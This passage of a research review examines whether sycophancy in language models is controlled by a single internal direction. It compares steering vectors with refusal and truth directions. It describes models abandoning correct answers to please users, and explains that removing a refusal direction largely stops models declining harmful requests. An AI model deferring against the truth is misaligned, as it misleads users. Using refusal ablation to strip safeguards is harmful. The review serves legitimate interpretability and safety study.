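# Sycophancy steering vectors compared with refusal and honesty directions in language models

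## Refusal, sycophancy and honesty as directions inside a model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to want instead of the answer it would otherwise give. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which planet is closest to the Sun, and it correctly answers Mercury. The user replies, "I don't think that's right," without offering any evidence, and the model apologises and changes its answer to Venus. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and rolled it back the following week because of this sort of behaviour. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term user feedback.

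Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tested two chat models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on trivia questions, using four scripted styles of pushback. When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of episodes. When the first answer was wrong, pushback corrected it only about 13% of the time. Larger models do better but still give in sometimes. In the trials of *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers and an explicit false claim changed 15 to 34%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up correct judgments for wrong ones in 18% of trials. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a comparison of sixty models, reports that newer models hold their position more often than older ones, so figures from small or old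 models probably overstate how often current ones give in.

Researchers can make a model defer more or less often by adding a single vector to its internal activations while it runs, but it is less clear what that vector controls. Refusal, the behaviour by which chat models decline harmful requests, seems to depend on one internal direction that works much like a switch. Honesty about what a model represents as true seems less concentrated in a single direction. Sycophancy might have its own switch, it might be a form of lying, or the word might cover one facet of a persona or several behaviours with no common control. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which companies seldom grant for their largest systems, so most of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Much of it is in preprints from 2025 and 2026.

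### Reading and writing a direction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token position it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, a layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on the vector at that one position. With h for the vector as it enters a layer:

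h̃ = h + Attn(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Each layer builds on the output of earlier layers, so changing h partway through can alter everything the later layers compute.

Much research on model internals assumes that a property of the text, or of the reply to come, corresponds to a direction in this space: the further h lies along the direction, the stronger the property. The plainest way to look for one is the difference in means:

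v = (average h over examples with the behaviour) − (average h over examples without it)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the method works. This example uses three activations from replies that show a behaviour and three from replies that don't.

| Example | Behaviour present? | Activation h | Score h · v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (5, 4) | 31 |
| B | yes | (6, 9) | 54 |
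| C | yes | (1, 2) | 11 |
| D | no | (2, 0) | 6 |
| E | no | (1, 3) | 15 |
| F | no | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first three average (4, 5) and the last three (1, 1), so v = (3, 4).

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off activations. Here the probe can be the score h · v, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For A, the score is 5 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 31. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The table has nine such pairs, and the positive example scores higher in all but one, where C scores 11 and E scores 15. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

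Steering writes to the activations instead of reading them. One form adds the vector:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. With α = 1, example D moves from (2, 0) to (5, 4), which is exactly where A lies. The other form removes the direction, an operation called projecting it out. First scale v to length 1, which gives v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then subtract from h whatever part of it lies along v̂:

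h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

The part along v̂ measures 6.2 for A and only 1.2 for D, but removing it leaves both at the same point, (1.28, −0.96), because they differed only along v. Projection leaves anything at right angles to v unchanged. Researchers can therefore use projection to test whether a behaviour needs the direction, and addition to test whether the direction is enough to produce it. Removing a direction this way is one kind of ablation, a term that also covers deleting other components, such as a single attention head.

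Most sycophancy steering vectors are differences in mean activations. Contrastive activation addition takes the means over paired answers to the same question, while the persona vectors method takes them over responses that do or don't display a described character trait. Researchers can compare vectors from different studies by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

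A high AUROC does not prove that the model uses the direction. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, distinguishes "readable" representations from "writable" ones. His probe on Llama-3-8B predicted, before the reply began, whether the model would agree with the user. Its AUROC was 0.81 at layer 8 and 0.72 at layer 24, yet steering at layer 24 had almost no effect. Replies stayed coherent when he raised the steering strength α to 2, but at 4 fewer than 68% were valid, and a drop in sycophancy among broken replies would not show that steering had worked.

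### Refusal as the standard of comparison

Chat models learn in training to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied what controls this behavior inside 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they subtracted the average activation over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones, and looked for a single vector of this kind that would control refusal.

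Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the direction was removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. On a second benchmark, under its standard settings, removing the direction worked far less well in the Llama-2 models than in the Qwen models.

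Little else changed in the largest model of each family. Its scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA, which has categories on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, covers topics close to those that models refuse. That may be right, but this one consistent side effect still complicates a comparison with honesty, because TruthfulQA is meant to measure truthfulness.

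Chat systems insert a few fixed template tokens between a user's message and the model's reply to mark where one ends and the other begins. Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction at these tokens. The best vector came from the last token in nine of the 13 models, from the fifth-from-last in three and from the second-from-last in one. The models therefore carry a usable refusal signal after processing the whole request and before producing the first word of the reply.

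Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and leave open what the direction means. It might represent refusal, harm, danger, or something no single word covers.

Later studies have qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation and found, in every model they tested, cones of up to five dimensions in which the vectors they sampled controlled refusal. They also showed that removing one direction can weaken another's presence in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. They still found several refusal directions when they required that removing one leave the others' presence unchanged at every layer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal,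 though steering with any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it.

The original finding about control still holds, since one vector can be enough to turn refusal on and off even if others would also work. Some of the alternatives have fewer side effects. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues trained reduced the damage to TruthfulQA performance by 40% on average, which suggests that part of the loss came from an imprecise choice of vector and not from changing refusal itself.

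### Belief, report and deference

Honesty calls for the same kind of separation that Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal. They read the residual stream of three chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. Activations at the instruction token grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then handled it wrongly, while those at the template token grouped by whether the model refused. The difference-in-means vectors from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2.

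Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone could not tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed a harmless request with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the model's answer from the correct "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". This showed that the harmfulness vector changed how the model assessed the request, and the refusal vector changed only how it responded. The two signals also differed in some jailbreaks (prompts built to get past refusal), where the refusal signal was low but the harmfulness signal was still high.

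On questions of fact, having a true belief, reporting it and deferring to the listener are distinct, though everyday talk about honesty conflates them. A model has a true belief, in a thin sense, when its activations represent a true statement as true and that representation affects its behavior. It reports the belief when it asserts the statement. It defers when the listener's view, rather than the model's own representation, determines what it asserts.

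*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model what it thinks, and the model answers 5. The model's activations may still mark 6 as the right answer, in which case it is reporting something it doesn't believe, which is at least close to lying. Or the user's claim may have changed the representation itself, so that the model now treats 5 as correct. Its answer then matches its belief, and the fault is gullibility. Or the model may never have been able to do the subtraction. The output is the same in all three cases. Agreement can also hide the problem when the user is right, because a model that says 6 only because the user said 6 has told the truth but might have said 5 just as readily to someone else.

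Uncertainty also makes sycophancy harder to identify. Some evaluations treat a model's first answer as its assessment and any later change as sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) instead measures how conformity varies with the model's uncertainty. If a model favoured its first answer only slightly, a user's objection is a fair reason to reconsider, and it seems harsh to call the change sycophancy.

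Belief-level honesty, the stronger property that people usually hope for, means that a model's assertions match what it represents as true, across topics and even when it has incentives to say otherwise. Testing for it requires a way to identify what the model represents as true.

The best-known candidate is a truth direction, which separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in three LLaMA-2 models using simple statements, such as that a certain city is in a certain country. They recorded activations at the end of each statement and subtracted the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones. They then added the resulting vector while the model judged a false statement of a different type, about the meaning of a Spanish word. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model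 labels a false statement true as confidently as it labels a true one. A direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the 70-billion-parameter one. In the reverse test, which tried to make the model label true statements false, it scored 0.97 and 0.95.

Marks and Tegmark used negated sentences to try to rule out the possibility that the vector tracks likely text rather than truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", their largest model ranks "France" as the most likely country, which makes the sentence false, and across such sentences true statements tended to be less probable. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on such datasets. Yet steering with a likely-text vector worked surprisingly well on the Spanish statements, scoring 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and Marks and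 Tegmark say they cannot explain why. The same experiments are further evidence against judging a direction by its accuracy alone. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, classified the Spanish statements about as well as the difference in means did, but in the smaller model steering with its directions changed the answers far less.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how such a direction might arise. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they reproduced one in a one-layer toy transformer. True statements in its training text tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones, so distinguishing them helped the model predict what came next.

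A truth direction covers only belief. Marks and Tegmark studied plain factual statements, not whether a model answers questions correctly, deceives, or complies with an instruction to answer falsely. They also concede that their statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". This matters for sycophancy, which often concerns how the model treats a claim that one particular person believes.

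### What counts as sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, defined sycophancy as responses that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones, and most later work starts from this definition. They found such responses in five AI assistants across four writing tasks and traced them partly to the training data, in which people were more likely to prefer a response that matched a user's views. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, count five ways researchers measure sycophancy. They also note that the word implies calculated insincerity for personal gain, a motive nobody has shown a language model to have. The terms below refer only to behaviour.

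Vennemeyer and colleagues define theirs with three quantities: the right answer, the user's claim and the model's reply.

- *Sycophantic agreement*: the model endorses a user's false claim although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. The reply of 5 to the user who thinks 18 − 12 = 5 is a case of it.
- *Genuine agreement*: the model endorses a user's claim that is true.
- *Sycophantic praise*: the reply contains exaggerated compliments to the user ("You are brilliant"), whatever the answer.

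Without the neutral question in the first definition, a model that can't subtract would seem sycophantic when it agreed with a wrong answer. But answering that question correctly shows only that the model can produce the right answer in another context, not what its activations represent as true when it agrees with the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

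In *capitulation*, the behaviour in the exchange about Mercury, the model gives a correct answer in one turn and drops it in the next, after the user pushes back. Capitulation is hard to count, partly because a model may either switch to a wrong answer or just withdraw the right one. Aamir and Bin Adil found that their Llama model withdrew the right answer without giving another at six times the rate of their Qwen model. They also found that searching replies for fixed strings understates the capitulation rate by 18 to 24 percentage points.

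A grader can also wrongly conclude that a model has abandoned its answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a model told that its friends disagree with it may reply that it has no friends, which only rejects the premise of the pushback. Such replies made up half of the apparent abandonments in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 98.6% in a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. A steering vector fitted to replies mislabelled in this way would partly capture a habit of correcting false premises.

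Sycophantic models may also validate users' feelings, accept the framing of a loaded question or agree with users on matters of taste, where there is no right answer. Researchers usually test for sycophancy on taste by presenting opposite views to the model in separate conversations. Agreement only with "cats are better than dogs" is an opinion, but if the model agrees just as warmly that dogs are better than cats, it is repeating the user's view.

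### Five tests of a gate

A gate is a low-dimensional internal variable that switches a behaviour on or off without changing the model's knowledge. Refusal is the standard example, and the refusal experiments suggest which tests a variable would have to pass to count as a gate for another behaviour.

1. *One direction suffices.* A single vector controls the behaviour across topics and phrasings, with no need for a new one each time.
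2. *Adding it produces the behaviour* in cases where the model would not otherwise show it.
3. *Removing it abolishes the behaviour* in cases where the model normally would.
4. *Other behaviours survive.* This is specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes its target and nothing else.
5. *The model's knowledge is untouched.* What it represents as true stays the same, and only its conduct changes.

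The second test is the easiest to pass and the least informative. A vector that made a model say yes to everything would also make it agree with users who believe the Earth is flat, but it would not be specific to sycophancy. The third test is harder to pass because a behaviour with several independent causes will persist when any one of them is removed.

For sycophancy, the fourth test depends on how the vector affects genuine agreement. Buchan distinguishes three possible effects of an anti-sycophancy vector. It might reduce only deference to the user. It might make the model disagree more with every claim, so that agreement with "the Earth is round" falls as fast as agreement with "the Earth is flat". Or it might reduce both deference and genuine agreement, but by different amounts. An experiment that tests only false claims can't distinguish these effects, because all three would reduce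 agreement with "the Earth is flat". Refusal has a milder form of the same problem, which is why Arditi and colleagues checked general benchmarks as well as harmful requests.

The fifth test distinguishes a change in deference from a change in belief. If adding a sycophancy vector made the model represent 18 − 12 as 5, the vector would be acting on belief and would belong with the truth directions. If the representation stayed at 6 while the reply changed to 5, the vector would be acting on the step from belief to report. Telling these cases apart requires a second measurement, either a truth probe or a question that inverts the task, like the one Zhao and colleagues used.

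Refusal does well on these tests, but not perfectly. It passes the first if one direction has to be sufficient but not the only one. In the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, adding the vector induced refusal of harmless requests, and removing it mostly ended refusal, though less completely in some model families than in others. The models kept their general abilities, apart from the dip on TruthfulQA. The evidence on the fifth test is thinner. It comes from the three smaller models that Zhao and colleagues studied, using refusal directions they extracted themselves, and it concerns the assessment of harm. It doesn't show whether removing the refusal direction also leaves a model's representation of plain facts unchanged, and the loss of a few points on TruthfulQA is a reason to test this.

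## The view that sycophancy is controlled by one direction, as refusal is

The simplest account of sycophancy is that a model's middle layers compute how much weight to give to pleasing the user, one direction represents the result, and later layers act on it. *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (2023), a post on experiments with Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, makes this case most directly. With a sycophancy vector added at a single layer, the model said that eating only dessert at every meal was a great idea. Asked whether we should agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy, it called the sum "an absolute truth". Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. When a self-described environmental scientist asked about renewable energy, the unsteered model claimed to be an environmental scientist too and agreed. With the vector subtracted, it declined to give an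 opinion and offered facts.

Adding the vector at a single layer made the model more agreeable in general, readier to share the user's opinions and to confirm misconceptions. If agreement came from many loosely related habits, the vector should have changed some of them and missed others. The post infers that the vector acts on a "concentrated decision point", and that the model computes it over several layers, since steering worked at several. The evidence is mostly example replies at layers chosen by hand, and subtracting the vector sometimes produced factual errors because the model became more disagreeable. But the hypothesis is clear and testable, and larger experiments followed.

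### How contrastive activation addition works

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) turned the approach into a standard procedure. It applied the procedure to seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2.

The method starts from questions with two answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. In one sycophancy question, a user describes his commitment to Sikhism and asks which statement the assistant agrees with more. The sycophantic option says that living by Sikh teachings is essential for spiritual fulfilment, and the other says that they are one route among several. In one refusal question, the user asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection, and the options are to give a tip or to decline. Panickssery and colleagues used 1,000 questions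 to build the sycophancy vector and 408 to build the refusal vector, with another 50 of each for testing.

For each question, they ran the model on two texts, one ending in the letter of the sycophantic answer and one ending in the other letter. They read the residual stream at the position of that letter, subtracted, and averaged over the N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(question + sycophantic letter) − h(question + other letter)]

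The two texts differ only in their last letter, so subtracting their activations removes most of what they encode about the topic and wording. The difference between "A" and "B" remains in each pair, but it should largely cancel in the average if each letter is the sycophantic answer about equally often.

The activation at the answer letter seems to contain some preparation for a sycophantic reply. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by letting the model continue after the letter. When the letter was that of the sycophantic option, the model wrote to Harjit, "As a Sikh, I completely agree," and then justified the choice.

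Panickssery and colleagues then added the vector at each layer in turn, with multipliers of 1 and −1, and measured the change on the test questions. For all seven behaviours, the effect peaked at or near layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. When the model generates text, the method adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They also scaled the vectors for different behaviours to the same length, so a multiplier of 1 changes the activations by the same amount for sycophancy as for refusal.

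Two further results fit the one-direction view. Vectors taken from layer 13 also worked at other layers, sometimes better at earlier ones, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had already used the information by then. Vectors from the base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15, so chat training may have built on directions that already existed.

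### Sycophancy and refusal side by side

Panickssery and colleagues steered both behaviours with the same method, so their results can be compared fairly directly. Each cell below gives the result with the vector subtracted, with no steering, and with the vector added.

| Test | Model | Sycophancy vector (−1 / 0 / +1) | Refusal vector (−1 / 0 / +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: probability of the answer showing the behaviour | 7B | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 |
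| Multiple choice: probability of the answer showing the behaviour | 13B | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 |
| Open-ended replies: GPT-4's score for the behaviour, 0 to 10 | 7B | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |
| General knowledge: probability of the correct answer | 13B | 0.58 / 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.63 / 0.59 |

On multiple-choice questions, adding the refusal vector made refusal more likely and subtracting it made refusal less likely, as we would expect if one direction controlled refusal. The total range was 0.47 in the 7B model. Subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced sycophancy in both models, but so did adding it. Panickssery and colleagues say that their vectors consistently steer all seven behaviours on these questions, which is hard to reconcile with the sycophancy results.

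On open-ended questions the pattern reversed. Adding the sycophancy vector more than doubled the sycophancy score GPT-4 assigned, though only to 1.26 out of 10, and subtracting the vector more than halved the score. The refusal vector had almost no effect. This isn't true of refusal vectors in general, since Arditi and colleagues induced refusal with vectors taken from real requests, at the tokens just before the reply, whereas this method takes its vectors from the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The data and the token position can evidently determine whether a vector works, so a weak result for sycophancy should also be interpreted cautiously.

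Subtracting the sycophancy vector, as a developer would to reduce sycophancy, lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, from 0.63 to 0.58. This drop is larger than it looks, because the questions were cut down to two options each and guessing scores 0.5. The model therefore lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Panickssery and colleagues describe the effect as not significant, and with 570 questions some of the drop may be noise. Still, Arditi and colleagues reported smaller changes when they removed the refusal direction from much larger models.

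In the 13B model, steering reduced sycophancy more than a system prompt did. The prompt, "You think for yourself and are always truthful", lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, and using both lowered it to 0.55.

Panickssery and colleagues also compared steering with fine-tuning the 7B model on the same data. On open-ended questions, the model fine-tuned to be sycophantic scored 0.00 for sycophancy, while the steered model scored 1.26. The fine-tuned model hadn't learned the behaviour even on the multiple-choice test questions, where it picked the sycophantic answer only 44% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The comparison therefore shows little about generalisation from multiple choice to free text, although they present it as a failure of fine-tuning to generalise.

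Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) provide the best check on newer and larger models in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They built CAA vectors for Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B from about 2,000 questions on politics and language research, then tested them on philosophy questions. The vectors reduced sycophancy in both models, so they carried over to a new subject, as a direction that controls sycophancy should. In Gemma, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 8.9 percentage points from a baseline of about 60%.

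Kelkar and colleagues also tested ten random vectors of the same size, a control that many steering experiments lack. The random vectors barely changed sycophancy in Gemma but, like the CAA vector, reduced it in Qwen. At the strength used for the CAA vector, they lowered the log-probability advantage of Qwen's sycophantic answer by 1.10 on average (standard deviation 0.83). The CAA vector lowered it more than the average random vector did, but not by a wide margin given that spread. Some of the apparent control over sycophancy in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model.

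### Persona vectors

CAA needs a large set of questions with matched answers. The persona vectors method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs only a description of the trait. For sycophancy, the description might say that the model puts the user's approval ahead of accuracy. The pipeline then has four steps:

1. From the description, a language model writes contrasting system prompts, some telling a chatbot to show the trait and some telling it to avoid the trait.
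2. The chatbot under study answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A judge model scores each response for the trait, and the pipeline discards responses that didn't follow their prompt.
4. The persona vector is the difference in means between the remaining responses with the trait and those without it.

The vector comes from text in the model's own words, not from a single letter, so it should be closer to how the model behaves in conversation. It is also less controlled, because two replies to the same question can differ in warmth, length and compliments as well as in whether they endorse a false claim, and any consistent difference ends up in the vector.

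Kelkar and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with demonstrating causal control of sycophancy and with showing that the vectors can be used to monitor a trait as well as change it. Monitoring uses the same score as the toy probe, h · v.

Fine-tuning a model on data that contain sycophantic replies makes such replies more likely. A developer can counteract this by subtracting the sycophancy persona vector after training, or by adding it during training and removing it at the end, which is called preventative steering. Preventative steering works because the vector already supplies the push towards sycophancy that would fit the data, so training builds less of it into the weights.

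The usual argument for preventative steering is that it preserves MMLU scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier checks had measured only capability. They applied the method to three models, using sycophancy and hallucination vectors, and added three safety benchmarks. Refusal behaviour changed by an amount that depended on the trait. This counts against the view that one direction cleanly controls sycophancy, because the fourth test requires other behaviours to stay intact. The evidence is indirect, though, because fine-tuning can itself affect refusal.

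### Detecting and inducing sycophancy in newer models

If one direction controls sycophancy, it should be possible to use that direction to detect sycophancy as well as to change it. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B using graded examples instead of simple pairs. They prompted a model to write a neutral reply, then rewrite it in three increasingly sycophantic steps and three steps in the opposite direction, which gave seven levels from −3 to +3.

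They then passed the activations at layer 19 through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of 65,536. They kept only the features whose average strength never fell from one level to the next, either from 0 up to +3 or from 0 down to −3. A simple classifier using these features distinguished sycophantic, neutral and opposing replies with up to 98.3% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge of the replies' text, was 60 to 64% accurate.

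Most of that gap probably isn't due to the features. A classifier that used ordinary contrastive pairs also reached 98.3% on the main dataset, although it fell to between 90 and 96.7% on three new sets of topics, where the best graded classifier stayed at 98.3% or above. The labels also put the judge at a disadvantage, because they record which instruction produced a reply. A separate judge rated the supposedly neutral replies at 6.04 on a scale from −10 to +10, well within the sycophantic range. A judge that called those replies sycophantic might well be right, but it would score lower on accuracy.

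Bohacek and colleagues also found that when they reduced the selected features to two dimensions, one tracked the intensity of sycophancy and the other the intensity of rejection of the user's view, with neutral replies along the diagonal. On the simplest version of the one-direction view, sycophancy and rejection would lie at opposite ends of one line. The result is only mild evidence against that view, because they chose separate features for the two halves of the scale, which makes this result more likely.

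To compare steering methods, they scored replies on a measure that combines emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, where lower is better. Persona vectors scored 0.43. Switching off the graded features scored 0.33, the same as the best system prompt. Scores varied widely across the 50 test scenarios, and the results table gives no score for the unsteered model, so it is unclear how much persona vectors reduced the score. But the ranking suggests that a single broad vector is not the best available way to control sycophancy.

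Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging evidence in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*. They studied assistants that keep notes on a user from earlier conversations. A misconception stored in those notes can lead the model to give a wrong answer. They built a vector from 100 pairs of replies, one endorsing a user's false belief and one correcting it. They then used it to steer four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters at around layer 20.

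Adding the vector usually induced sycophancy. On questions of fact, Phi-3.5 Mini and Mistral 7B endorsed significantly more misconceptions according to all three judge models, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so according to two. Llama 3.1 8B did not change significantly. In a smaller check at layer 20, with 60 questions and one judge, the increases were 38 percentage points for Phi, 21 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen.

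Subtracting the vector had very little effect. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues ran 600 comparisons of negative steering with no steering. After correction for multiple tests, none showed a significant reduction in sycophancy, and two showed an increase. In Llama, the apparent reductions at some layers came with broken text and accuracy of 3 to 15%, so the model was answering badly rather than correcting the user. Most comparisons used only 50 questions per task, so a reduction of a few points could have gone undetected.

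This is the opposite of the multiple-choice result in Llama 2, where subtracting the vector worked and adding it failed. If one direction controlled sycophancy, both should work. Subtracting a fixed amount differs from projecting a direction out, so these experiments don't rule out that full removal would work better. But they suggest that the sycophancy vector in these models can cause some deference but isn't what normally causes it.

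### Variation across inputs and prompts

An average effect can also hide inputs on which steering fails or backfires. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 datasets, one of them on sycophancy, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured the model's propensity on each question as

m = (logit of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (logit of the other answer)

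A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. They computed m at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it does the reverse. If half of the questions in a dataset have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average is 1, which looks like success even though the vector does the reverse of what was intended on half of the questions.

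For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled, not from the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the target answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No. The vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular label, and that label differed between datasets. Balancing keeps the label out of the average vector, but it doesn't stop the label from affecting how strongly the model responds to steering.

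Changing the prompt had a milder effect. Tan and colleagues added instructions such as "You are a sycophant" or "You are not a sycophant" and reused vectors from the original prompts. Behaviours that were easy to steer before the change mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors transferred less well when the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use steering to produce behaviour a model doesn't normally show.

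Steerability also depended more on the behaviour than on the model. The rank correlation between behaviours' steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77, although the two models differ in size, design and training data. Tan and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that some behaviours resisted steering because a single dataset may mix several behaviours that the model represents separately. They didn't test this, but it is the main alternative to the view that one direction controls sycophancy.

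These experiments used older models and multiple-choice answers, and later work has explained some of the variation. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points to a weakness in CAA itself, which ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. In the toy example, adding v = (3, 4) raises every score by 25, so example D goes from 6 to 31, while A, which already shows the behaviour, goes from 31 to 56.

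*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two properties of the training activations that predict whether a steering vector will work. One is how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate. The other is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the difference for each pair and the final vector. Pairing A with D, B with E and C with F in the toy example gives differences of (3, 4), (5, 6) and (1, 2), which average (3, 4) and have a directional agreement of 0.99. Differences of (9, 0), (−9, 8) and (9, 4) also average (3, 4), but their agreement is only 0.52, so the same vector summarises them poorly. If sycophancy has one direction, the differences for its pairs should align like those in the first set, across different topics and kinds of deference.

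### Why a coarse vector can work on a mixed behaviour

The original argument for a concentrated decision point was that one vector at one layer changed so much. A mathematical result from EleutherAI weakens this inference. For a concept with two values, such as sycophantic or not, the difference in means is "worst-case optimal" as a vector to add, meaning it is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know how the model reads the concept.

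Suppose a later part of the model measures sycophancy with a linear score, w · h + b, where w is unknown. If δ is the difference in means, the sycophantic examples score w · δ higher on average than the others. If w · δ is zero, the two groups have the same average score, and under any convex loss, including those usually used to fit probes, the score predicts the label no better than a constant guess. If w · δ is negative, the sycophantic examples score lower on average. Any score that beats guessing must therefore have w · δ > 0, so adding δ to the activations raises it.

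No other direction has this guarantee. In the toy example, δ = (3, 4). One part of the model might read the first coordinate, with w = (1, 0), and another might use w = (−1, 2). Both give the examples with the behaviour a higher average score than those without it. Adding (1, 0) raises the first score by 1 but lowers the second by 1. Adding (3, 4) raises the two scores by 3 and 5. A later post from EleutherAI extends the result from adding a concept to erasing one.

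The guarantee holds even when the behaviour is a mixture. Suppose flattering replies differ from ordinary ones by (6, 0), and replies endorsing false claims differ by (0, 8). These shifts are at right angles, so the model could control each behaviour separately. A researcher who labels both kinds of reply "sycophantic" and uses equal numbers of each will get the average, (3, 4). Adding that vector applies half of each shift, so both behaviours increase together, as they would if a single direction controlled them.

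Both views therefore predict a broad effect from one vector. The guarantee covers only the direction of the change, not its size, and only for activations like those that were averaged, which fits the uneven results across questions and prompts. The guarantee also applies to every linear score that distinguishes the two sets of examples, including scores unrelated to deference. If the sycophantic examples are warmer or contain more affirmative answers, adding the vector will also make the model warmer and more likely to say yes, and subtracting it may make the model less likely to agree with true claims.

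Vectors other than the difference in means also work. Kelkar and colleagues found that ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which are almost at right angles to the CAA vector, achieved on average 68% of its effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. This doesn't refute the idea of a gate, because refusal also has several working directions, but it does mean that a vector can steer sycophancy without being the one the model itself uses.

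## The view that sycophancy is a form of lying

Successful steering leaves open what normally makes a model defer. One proposal is that sycophancy has no control of its own because it is a kind of lying. The argument runs as follows:

1. When a user makes a false claim, the model represents the claim as false.
2. The model affirms the claim anyway.
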